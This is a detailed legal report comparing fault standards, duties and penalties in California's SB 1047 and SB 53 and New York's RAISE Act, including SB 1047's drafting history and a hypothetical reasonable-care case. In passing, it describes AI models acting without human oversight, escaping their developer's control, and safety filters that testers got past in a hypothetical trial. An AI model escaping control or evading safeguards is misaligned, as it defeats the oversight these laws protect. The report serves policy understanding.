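# Fault, care standards and penalties in California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

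## What are these laws, and which legal terms are needed to compare them?

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are attempts by American states to regulate the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three concern the companies that train *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models whose training took an extraordinary amount of computing power. This report calls these companies *developers*. The laws address very large harms, such as those from a biological weapon built with a model's help or a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself.

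The measures differ in what the state must prove to hold a developer at fault for releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous. The state might have to prove that the developer was careless, that it knowingly lied, or only that it never produced a required document. SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of reasonable care. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish safety plans, follow them, report serious incidents and not mislead anyone about the risks.

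### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI legislation, dates SB 1047 to 7 February 2024. Its author was state senator Scott Wiener. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate passed it on 29 August, according to the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), so it never took effect.

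Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published recommendations in June 2025. Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, to implement those recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

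New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the state Senate on 12 June 2025, as its sponsor Gounardes (2025) announced in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). But Hochul had negotiated a chapter amendment, New York's name for a follow-up bill that revises a law the governor has just signed. The second chamber passed the amendment on 11 March 2026, Hochul signed it on 27 March, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled largely on SB 53, so this report distinguishes the Act as passed from the Act as amended.

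Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law that is also built around transparency, safety plans and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

### Levels of fault

The law distinguishes levels of fault largely by what the wrongdoer knew or should have known. A driver whose delivery van has ageing brakes can illustrate these levels.

A *strict violation* is complete as soon as the act or omission occurs. Suppose the state requires every van on the road to carry a current inspection sticker. A driver whose sticker expired last week has broken the rule, even if the brakes are sound and the driver is a careful person who misread the date. New York's criminal code calls this idea "strict liability". The New York State Senate's *Requirements for criminal liability in general and for offenses of strict liability* applies the term to offences that require no culpable mental state.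 A strict rule is easy to enforce because the state only has to show that the sticker had expired.

To establish *negligence*, the state must prove more. Suppose the sticker is now current, but the brakes have squealed for a month and the driver, who sincerely believes the van is safe, has not had them checked. That belief is no defence, because the test is what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, and such a person would have had the brakes checked. California judges describe the test to juries in almost those words. Justia's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, a copy of the state's model jury instruction, defines negligence as the failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm, whether by acting or by failing to act. A companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), applies the standard to drivers, who must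 keep a lookout and control their speed.

*Reasonable care* is thus a standard, and a judge or jury decides afterwards what it required. No statute needs to mention squealing brakes, so the standard can cover dangers that no legislator foresaw, but the driver cannot look up in advance exactly what the law demands. The related phrase *unreasonable risk* works the same way. All driving puts other people at some risk. The risk becomes unreasonable when the driver ought not to impose it, given how bad the accident could be and how easily new brake pads would prevent it.

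*Recklessness* also requires awareness of the risk. For example, a mechanic tells the driver that the brakes could fail any day, and the driver understands this but drives through school traffic anyway. The New York State Senate's *Culpability; definitions of culpable mental states* (2014) says a person is reckless when they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregard it, and doing so is a gross departure from how a reasonable person would behave. The state therefore has to prove the driver's state of mind, usually with the mechanic's testimony or email.

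*Knowledge* means being aware of a fact, not just a risk, as when a driver knows that the brakes have failed completely. It matters most where a law concerns statements. If the driver then writes "brakes in good order" on a form, the statement is false whether or not the driver believes it, but it is knowingly false only if the driver knows the brakes have failed.

The Model Penal Code is a template for American criminal statutes. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the code ranks these states of mind, from most to least blameworthy, as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A driver who aims the van at someone acts with purpose. If the government has to prove only knowledge, it does not have to show that anyone wanted the harm.

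The definitions of recklessness and knowledge above come from criminal law, while the three AI measures provide for civil suits, so applying these terms to AI requires some care. The difference matters most for negligence. Criminal negligence in New York requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, while ordinary civil negligence, the sense relevant here, requires only a failure to take reasonable care.

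When a criminal offence requires a particular state of mind, the statute ordinarily names it with a word such as "knowingly" or "recklessly". New York has codified this convention in *Construction of statutes with respect to culpability requirements* (New York State Senate). By analogy, a duty in an AI law that contains the word "knowingly" requires proof of knowledge, a duty to take "reasonable care" requires proof of carelessness, and a duty with no such word looks strict. This analogy is only a starting point, since a court could read a civil statute differently.

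### Who can sue, and for what

A *civil penalty* is money that a wrongdoer pays to the state for breaking a statute. *Damages* compensate someone for harm. The driver with the expired sticker may owe a penalty even though the van never touched anyone. Nobody can collect damages for negligence from that driver, however bad the brakes were, because nobody was injured. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* lists three elements of a negligence claim: a duty to use due care, a breach of that duty, and an injury that the breach legally caused.

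This gap matters little for ordinary drivers, since crashes are frequent and most are survivable, but it matters a lot for a technology whose feared accidents are rare and enormous. A company may not have enough money to compensate the victims of a mass-casualty event, and money would not bring back the dead. These limits explain the interest in *pre-harm enforcement*, meaning action by the state before anyone has been hurt. Examples are a police officer taking the van off the road because its brakes are bad, and a court issuing an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it.

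The laws also specify who may sue to enforce them. In *attorney general enforcement*, the state's chief legal officer brings the case, so there is no case if that office has other priorities. A *private right of action* lets a private person sue under the statute. SB 53 allows only the attorney general to recover its civil penalty, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), although certain employees can sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting dangers or violations. Both versions of the RAISE Act disclaim a private right of action. SB 1047 likewise authorized the attorney general to bring its main enforcement suit.

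All three measures leave duties and remedies under other laws in place, including the ordinary law of negligence. A person injured by a frontier model could therefore still try to sue the developer for carelessness, though it would be difficult to prove that the carelessness caused the injury. That person could not use SB 53 or the RAISE Act itself as the ground for the suit.

The last distinction, which most separates SB 1047 from its successors, is between a *duty to act carefully* and a *duty to disclose*. Suppose one rule requires van drivers to keep their brakes in reasonable repair, and another requires them to post an accurate maintenance record on the door. A driver who posts a truthful record of bad brakes has obeyed the disclosure rule but broken the care rule. The hope behind disclosure is that drivers will fix their brakes because they expect customers, journalists and officials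 to read the record.

A legislature can also combine the two by requiring the driver to post a maintenance plan and follow it. The driver must then meet a standard of conduct, but one that the driver wrote. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledged that disclosure has limits, saying that the law aims for more transparency but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York's amended Act contains nearly the same sentence. Legislative findings explain a law's purpose but do not by themselves create a duty that the state can enforce.

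### Whom the laws cover, and what harm counts

All of the texts start with models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, then add different financial tests. Two practices affect the count. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on additional data, and *distillation* is using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The figures below come from the two California texts already named, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) for the Act as passed, and the amending bill, S. 8828, of the New York State Senate (2026).

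| Text | Computing operations | Cost or revenue | Deaths or injuries | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26; at least 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Computing cost over $100 million; over $10 million for fine-tuning | "Mass casualties", no number given | At least $500 million |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26, including later fine-tuning | No minimum for a frontier developer; annual revenue over $500 million for a "large" one | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
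| RAISE Act as passed | More than 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Computing cost over $100 million, or over $5 million if distilled; developer's total over $100 million | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion |
| RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

The move from a cost threshold to a revenue threshold changes which developers face the full obligations. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed would both have fully covered a company with no sales that spends $150 million on computing power for one model above the 10^26 threshold. Under SB 53, that company is a frontier developer but not a large one, so only the lighter tier of obligations applies. If a company with billions in revenue trains an equally large model for $80 million, SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would not have covered the model, but SB 53 places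 the company in its upper tier. During SB 53's passage, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, one of several changes that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed to opponents' concerns.

SB 1047 also extended further, to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. Its definitions would have been easier to update than SB 53's, because a state agency was to reset the computing thresholds by regulation every year, while under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Both versions of New York's law apply only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and both exempt academic research at accredited universities.

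As for harm, SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed used the term *critical harm*. In SB 1047 it covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, together with an open-ended category of other harms of comparable severity. The original RAISE Act kept the weapons and the autonomous crimes and dropped the open-ended category. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act speak instead of *catastrophic risk*, which has three routes:

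- expert-level help in creating or releasing one of the same four kinds of weapon;
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The deaths or losses must arise from a single incident, so a model that contributed to sixty unconnected deaths would not meet the definition. A fall in a company's share value does not count toward the billion dollars.

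The older definitions, in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed, refer to crimes that require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". This phrase applies to the *model's* conduct, which meets this part of the definition if it would have been such a crime had a human done it. The phrase is easy to misread as a test of the developer's state of mind, but it sets no such test.

The two terms also differ in kind, because a critical harm is an event, while a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that an event will occur. A legislature that wants to act before a critical harm happens therefore has to add a further test, as SB 1047 did by forbidding the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of one. The definition of catastrophic risk does not depend on whether the developer could reasonably have reduced the risk.

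## What did SB 1047's duty of reasonable care demand?

SB 1047 would have required the developer of a *covered model*, its term for a frontier model above the cost threshold, to take reasonable care to keep that model from causing a critical harm. Some obligations began before training, some began before release, and others recurred every year. The bill would also have banned the release of a model that was too dangerous and imposed requirements that did not depend on how careful the developer was, such as publishing a document or signing a statement.

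### The duties from training onwards

Under the final text, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, a developer had to meet several requirements before it began training the model. It needed reasonable cybersecurity, suited to the risks and to highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a *full shutdown*, which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that outsiders had downloaded. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of a June draft, explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into its hardware and did not need to put a kill switch in the model itself.

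The main requirement before training was a written *safety and security protocol*. It had to specify protections that would amount to reasonable care if carried out successfully, and a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The procedure had to account for ways people might later change the model, such as fine-tuning it, connecting it to other tools or removing its safeguards. The protocol also had to describe the conditions for a full shutdown, and its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them.

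Developers could choose their own methods, but their protocols had to meet content requirements. The blogger thezvi joked in *Guide to SB 1047* that a company could meet the bare definition of a protocol with a document promising to laugh at safety, but such a document would have failed those requirements.

The developer then had to follow the protocol as written, make senior staff responsible for compliance, and review the document every year. It had to publish a copy, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information, and the attorney general could ask for the full version. A catch-all clause required the developer to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks, so the protocol was not a complete list of its responsibilities.

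More duties applied before release. In fact they applied before any use of the model except training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance, so a company that kept a model private but used it to write its own software would also have had to meet them. The developer had to:

- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
- record its tests and results, as far as reasonably possible, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests;
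- take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against critical harm;
- take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm from them, back to the model.

The last of these, *attribution*, matters most for models that act on their own. If an AI agent broke into a power company's network, investigators would need to know which model had done it. The bill required attribution only "to the extent reasonably possible".

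The developer had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of first using or releasing the model in this way, and another every year while the model remained in use. Each statement had to explain how the signer had checked compliance, and assess both the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that following the protocol would not be enough. The first statement was due after release, so the bill did not create a licence or an approval process.

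From 1 January 2026, an outside auditor would have examined the developer's compliance every year. The auditor's report would have listed any violations and assessed the company's internal controls, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy. Under the June draft, a developer would have needed an auditor's certificate of compliance from 2028 before using or releasing a model. The final text dropped this requirement but started audits two years earlier.

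SB 1047's auditors also had to judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care, which is harder than checking for a published protocol. Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, raised this point in a letter to Newsom on 21 August. It thought the arrangement could produce well-defined auditing standards or, if the state implemented it poorly, audits that missed the core safety questions.

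Finally, developers had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of the incident, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Reportable events included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its *weights* (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and a critical failure of safety controls. An event counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

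### Reasonable care, unreasonable risk and the ban on release

Only some of these duties depended on care. The table shows where the final text used each phrase.

| Duty | "Reasonable care" | "Unreasonable risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Protections specified in the protocol | Yes | Yes |
| Testing procedure in the protocol | Yes | Yes |
| Other appropriate measures | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards before use or release | Yes | No, refers to critical harm itself |
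| Attribution of the model's actions | Yes | No |
| Ban on use or release | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No, but protections must be "reasonable" | No |
| Shutdown capability, following and publishing the protocol, audits, compliance statements, incident reports | No | No |

The duties in the last row look strict. A developer that forgot to hire an auditor would have broken the law even if its model was safe. Incident reporting is a partial exception, because the deadline depended on what the developer had learned.

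SB 1047 required the protocol to satisfy "the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but oddly, no clause imposed that duty in those words. The catch-all clause on other appropriate measures came closest, and a court would probably have read it together with the protocol requirement.

"Reasonable care" describes what the developer does, while "unreasonable risk" describes the model. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supporters of the bill circulated, defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This definition is circular, but in practice a court would weigh the danger against the cost of reducing it.

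The ban on release used only the second phrase. A developer could not make a model available, or use it beyond the same exceptions for training, evaluation and compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This differs from a duty of care. Suppose a van driver takes the van to a competent mechanic, who misses a crack in the brake line. The driver has taken reasonable care, but the van is still unfit for the road. The driver would not be at fault under a rule requiring careful maintenance, but might be under a rule against driving a dangerous van.

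SB 1047 contained both a duty of care and a ban. A developer who was careless with a harmless model would have broken the duty but not the ban. Because the ban did not mention care or knowledge, a careful developer might have broken it if their model had a serious flaw that nobody could have found. The word "unreasonable" would have allowed a court to avoid that result by judging the risk on what the developer could have known at the time, but the text did not settle whether it should.

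Earlier drafts stated the ban less clearly, requiring developers to "refrain from" releasing such a model. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection checked a dictionary and worried that "refrain" only obliged a developer to try its best. The committee replaced it with a plain prohibition. Early drafts also required developers to refrain from *training* a model if an unreasonable risk remained, but the final text dropped that requirement.

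Developers also had to take care with modified copies of their models, and the same staff were unsure whether this was possible. They cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 *tokens* (fragments of text). OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures that the staff treated with caution. Yet the original developer remained responsible even for copies that others had fine-tuned with almost a third of the computing power set as the threshold for a new model. It is hard to see how anyone could guarantee the safety of every such copy, but a duty of reasonable care is easier to meet because it does not require a guarantee.

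thezvi read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for any fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million. Read literally, though, the final definition of a derivative included lightly fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Cheaper fine-tuning would still have mattered, since the protocol's tests had to address later modifications of every kind.

### How a court would have judged reasonable care

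The bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

1. the quality of its protocol;
2. how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
3. whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with comparably powerful models;
4. the quality and rigour with which it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

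All four points were "relevant but not conclusive". At trial, both sides could have presented evidence on each point and the court would have had to consider it, but no single point would have decided the case. The bill therefore gave developers no safe harbour. A company that wrote an excellent protocol and followed it exactly could still have lost if the court found that a reasonable developer would have done more. A company with a mediocre protocol could have won if its actual precautions were sound.

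A developer's failure to follow its protocol would not have been conclusive evidence of carelessness, but it would still have violated the bill, which separately required developers to implement their protocols as written.

The comparison with other developers is the consideration most likely to mislead, because few companies train models of this size, and if all of them had weak protocols, a "comparable" protocol would prove little. Since the comparison was not conclusive, a court could still have found the whole industry careless. Ordinary negligence law treats industry custom in much the same way, as relevant but not conclusive evidence of what is reasonable. The comparison would also have pushed developers to keep up with one another, since one company's improvement could make its competitors' protocols look inferior.

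The bill did not limit courts to these four points, so a developer could presumably have argued that a precaution was too expensive given how little risk it removed. Developers would also have had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Ignoring a recommendation would not automatically have been a violation, but the attorney general could have used it as evidence. The bill did not specify how to weigh these factors, which is partly why opponents called the standard vague.

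### How the wording changed during 2024

The duty of reasonable care was a late addition to SB 1047. As Wiener introduced it in February, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a *positive safety determination*. The developer could make one only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a *hazardous capability* or come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable one of the catastrophes listed in the bill in a way that would be significantly harder without the model. The developer had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

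This determination exempted a developer from the bill's heavier duties. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but only if it had cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a protocol, and if no unreasonable risk remained.

Because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, the draft let it make the determination by comparing the planned model with another one. The new model qualified if it would perform worse on the relevant benchmarks than a model that had already qualified, or than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on SB 1047* explained that, in principle, only the developers of the most powerful models would have to make their case without such a comparison. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, a developer that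 made a good-faith error would still count as compliant, but it had to report the error within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it met the other requirements.

On 16 April the California Legislature renamed the determination a *limited duty exemption* and made it optional, changing "shall" to "may". The developer still had to reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. By early June, the developer instead needed "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have such a capability and would not come close to one.

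The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption that same month. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that a developer had to train a model to learn whether it qualified, but had to settle the question before training. Committee staff added that it made little sense to exempt some models entirely from a bill based on the assumption that models above a certain size were inherently risky.

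That left "reasonable assurance" as the main standard. The phrase had applied to protocols since February. After the June changes, a protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to identify specific tests sufficient to provide that assurance.

In mid-August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener made the change because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. The same amendments let developers choose specific tests later, because they now had to record them before deployment rather than specify them before training.

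Each version would have required a developer to show something different:

- **Positive safety determination or limited duty exemption:** the developer could rule out a dangerous capability, or by June give reasonable assurance that there was none. If it could not, it lost the exemption and the full duties applied.
- **Reasonable assurance:** the protocol and tests justified confidence that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Hard work was not enough if the evidence remained weak.
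- **Reasonable care:** the developer behaved as a reasonable developer would have behaved. Evidence could remain uncertain without putting the developer at fault, provided that it dealt with the uncertainty sensibly.

The August change therefore shifted the bill's focus from the result to the developer's conduct. The result still mattered, however, because the ban on release concerned the model itself.

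Anthropic was partly responsible for this change. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if it was amended. It objected to letting the state sue companies, before any harm had occurred, over whether their tests provided "reasonable assurance", arguing that AI safety was too new to have settled best practices. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety policy, but still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It proposed that companies decide what to put in their protocols. If a catastrophe then happened, the quality of a company's protocol would help determine whether the company had exercised "reasonable care".

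The final bill adopted much of this. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* repeated a TechCrunch report that many of the August amendments followed Anthropic's suggestions. Those amendments put the four considerations into the statute itself, but a very similar list had already appeared in the California Legislature's April text, which would have required a proposed state office to use it in drafting model jury instructions. That earlier list included the rigour of the protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols.

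Legislators also rejected some of Anthropic's requests. The company wanted 15 days to report incidents, but the bill kept the 72-hour deadline. It wanted the considerations to apply after a catastrophe, but the final text applied them whenever a court decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care. In its August letter, Anthropic described the result as "halfway" between its proposal and the original bill, and thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Anthropic would have been subject to the law, so its support is some evidence that a large developer could comply, but weaker evidence that the compromise was strict enough.

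### What the duty added to ordinary negligence

California's negligence rule is in section 1714 of the Civil Code, which the Senate Judiciary Committee listed among the existing laws relevant to SB 1047. Supporters argued that, given this rule, the bill required little that was new. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* claims that developers were already liable for failing to take reasonable care, and that the bill made this liability clearer.

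SB 1047 borrowed the reasonable person standard from negligence law, along with the practice of weighing the burden of a precaution against the risk it removes. It also borrowed ideas about causation. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. If the criminal could have built an equally dangerous model just as easily without the developer's work, the developer has not "materially enabled" the harm, and ordinary tort law would reach the same result.

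The timing of liability under SB 1047 was new, because a careless release would itself have been a violation even if nobody was hurt. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction at that point, although civil penalties would generally have required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

SB 1047 would also have written into statute a duty for developers to investigate catastrophic misuse of their models and take reasonable measures against it. Negligence law leaves courts to decide how far developers must guard against other people's crimes, so an injured person suing under ordinary law would have to persuade a court that this duty exists. Anthropic argued that developers owe it because they can train a model to refuse. It contrasted them with laptop manufacturers, whom courts would not blame if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, because they have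 no realistic way to prevent it.

In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to reconstruct what the company knew and did from whatever records it happened to keep. SB 1047 would also have required the company to create many of those records in advance: a protocol, test results, audits and signed statements. thezvi considered this transparency the bill's main practical effect.

The bill's duty of care was narrower than negligence law in that it covered only critical harms. Someone who suffered a smaller injury from a model would still have had to rely on existing law. "Clarifying existing law" is a fair description of the bill's standard of care, but it leaves out the duties that applied before any harm occurred.

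### An ambiguous test result

A made-up example shows how the considerations might have worked. A developer tests whether its new model helps untrained people plan the production of a dangerous virus. It gives half of a group of volunteers the model and the other half an ordinary search engine. The volunteers with the model score 15 percent higher, but because the group is small, the true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to 35 percent.

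The company's protocol forbids release if the measured difference is above 20 percent. A staff biologist asks for a larger trial, which would take six weeks. The executives decline and release the model on schedule, with a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions. Testers had got past the filter in 3 of 50 attempts. The attorney general later argues that the company failed to take reasonable care.

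*Quality of the protocol.* The 20 percent rule is clear and easy to check, which helps the company. But the protocol has no instructions for a result too uncertain to show whether the model is over the threshold. The attorney general would call this an obvious gap, because small trials often produce such results. The company would reply that the science of testing models is young.

The company followed its protocol, since 15 is less than 20. This is the company's best point, but following a flawed rule does not make the rule adequate. If the protocol had required the company to repeat inconclusive tests, the company would have lost this point and committed a separate violation by not implementing the protocol as written.

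The company's protocol would be compared with those of other developers. If two competitors' published protocols required a second trial whenever the plausible range crossed the limit, the company's protocol would be inferior on the point in dispute. If no competitor had such a rule, the company could call its protocol comparable, and the attorney general would have to argue that the whole industry was too lax.

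To assess the rigour of risk management, the court would look closely at how the executives handled the biologist's request. If they rejected it in one line because a competitor was about to launch, their records would count heavily against them. They would be in a much better position if they had written down their reasons, improved the filter and limited access to vetted customers while the larger trial ran.

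The court would weigh the evidence as a whole and ask whether a reasonable developer, facing a small but real chance of helping someone cause mass deaths, would have accepted a six-week delay or found another way to reduce the risk. The attorney general has the stronger case on these facts, mainly because the delay would have been short and the possible harm was enormous. The answer could well be different if the trial had needed two years or if the filter had held in every attempt.

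Under the spring drafts, the company could not have used those results to claim the exemption, because its own data allowed for a 35 percent improvement and it therefore could not reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. The attorney general could also have argued that the trial was not sufficient for "reasonable assurance", however conscientiously the company had run it, because it could not distinguish no effect from a large one.

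The result would not have been a reportable incident under the final bill, because a worrying test score is not a theft, an escape or a failure of controls. But the company's first compliance statement, due within 30 days of release, would have had to assess the risk that the protocol was inadequate. An honest statement would have disclosed the uncertain trial to the attorney general.

The ban on release would have continued to apply after launch, because it covered making a model available as well as launching it. If the company ran the larger trial after all, two months after launch, and found a difference of 30 percent, its original decision might still have been reasonable on the evidence it had then. But if the filter still leaked and the remaining risk was unreasonable, the company would have had to fix the model or withdraw it.

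## What would breaking SB 1047 have cost, and when could the state act?

If the company in that example had kept selling a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the attorney general could have brought a civil suit against it. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty based on the cost of the computing power used to train the model, but only if the violation had caused harm or put public safety at imminent risk. Even without harm or imminent risk, the state could have asked a judge to order the company to comply.

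### What the attorney general could ask for

The final text, as the California Legislature passed it, offered these remedies:

| Remedy | What the state had to show | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage penalty | A violation, from 1 January 2026 onwards, that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that was an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Up to 10% of the computing cost of training for a first violation, up to 30% for a later one |
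| Injunction, or a court declaration of what the law required | A violation, plus whatever courts ordinarily require | None |
| Damages | A violation and a loss it caused | The loss |
| Punitive damages | Oppression, fraud or malice | No limit in the bill |
| Legal fees and costs | A successful suit | The state's expenses |
| Whistleblower penalty | A breach of the whistleblower rules that would also violate the Labor Code | Set by the Labor Code |
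| Fines on auditors and operators of large computing clusters | A breach of their own duties | $50,000 for an operator's first violation, $100,000 for later violations, $10 million in total for related ones |

The court could also grant any other relief it thought appropriate.

Penalties would have gone into a state law enforcement fund. The final text did not say who would receive damages, though the June draft had awarded them to "persons aggrieved". They would presumably have gone to the people harmed, since the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes them as redress.

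Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish the defendant. The bill took its standard for them from section 3294 of California's Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Carelessness alone would not have been enough. If executives had hidden test results showing that their model could help people build a weapon, that might have met the standard.

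The percentage penalty had no state-of-mind requirement of its own, so the fault the state had to prove depended on which duty the developer had broken. If the developer had failed to put safeguards in place, the state had to prove a lack of reasonable care. If the developer had never built the required shutdown capability, that omission was enough if it caused harm or an imminent danger.

The fines on auditors seem to contain a drafting error. Calvin described them as penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresent facts. But the one fine that applied regardless of the auditor's state of mind refers to a paragraph requiring the developer to publish the audit report, while the ban on misrepresentation is in the next paragraph. An auditor who lied would still have owed a fine under another clause, which covered intentional and reckless violations.

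### When the percentage penalty applied

The percentage penalty applied only if the violation itself caused the harm or created the danger. Suppose a developer forgets to publish its safety and security protocol, and a thief then uses its model to steal $40,000. The developer has broken the law, but publishing the protocol would not have stopped the thief, so the developer does not owe the penalty. It could owe the penalty if the thief succeeded because it carelessly left out a safeguard that the bill required.

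A single injury or theft would have been enough, even if it was not a critical harm. Read literally, the trigger also covered a developer that was itself the victim. If thieves stole a model's weights because of the company's poor cybersecurity, the company's violation would have led to a "theft or misappropriation of property".

SB 1047 limited when the attorney general could seek the percentage penalty, not when the attorney general could sue, and an ordinary injury would have met that limit. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from two days before the veto, wrongly stated that the attorney general could sue only when a critical harm was imminent or had already occurred.

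The other trigger, "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", would probably have caused more argument in court. The bill did not define "imminent". A model that is helping someone assemble a weapon this week presumably qualifies. It is less clear whether a model on public sale qualifies if it could help someone do this but nobody is known to be trying. A court would also have had to decide whether "imminent" described only the risk or the threat as well. If a threat did not have to be imminent, the state could have sought penalties much earlier.

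### How large the penalty could be

The penalty was a share of the cost of the computing power used in training, at average market prices for cloud computing at the time. A developer that owned its chips, or had negotiated a discount, would still have had its penalty calculated at the market price. These are the maximum amounts:

| Computing cost of training | First violation (10%) | Each later violation (30%) |
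|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

The first row is effectively the lowest maximum penalty for a newly trained model, because the bill covered such models only above a cost threshold. All the figures are maximums, and the bill gave judges no list of factors for choosing a lower amount.

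The total penalty also depended on how a court counted violations, and the bill did not specify how to count them. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on computing power for a model, then breaks three separate duties in releasing it, and each breach contributes to an injury. If the court treats the release as one violation, the maximum is $50 million. If it counts three, the maximum is $50 million for the first and $150 million for each of the other two, or $350 million in total.

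The bill also did not specify whether a violation involving a second model would count as "subsequent". If so, a company could owe $10 million for a first violation involving a $100 million model and then $300 million for a second involving a $1 billion model.

The maximum penalty was also unclear for fine-tuned models. A company that spent $12 million on sufficiently extensive fine-tuning of someone else's covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model. If only its own spending counted as training, its maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $1.2 million. If the original training counted too, the maximum could have been many times larger.

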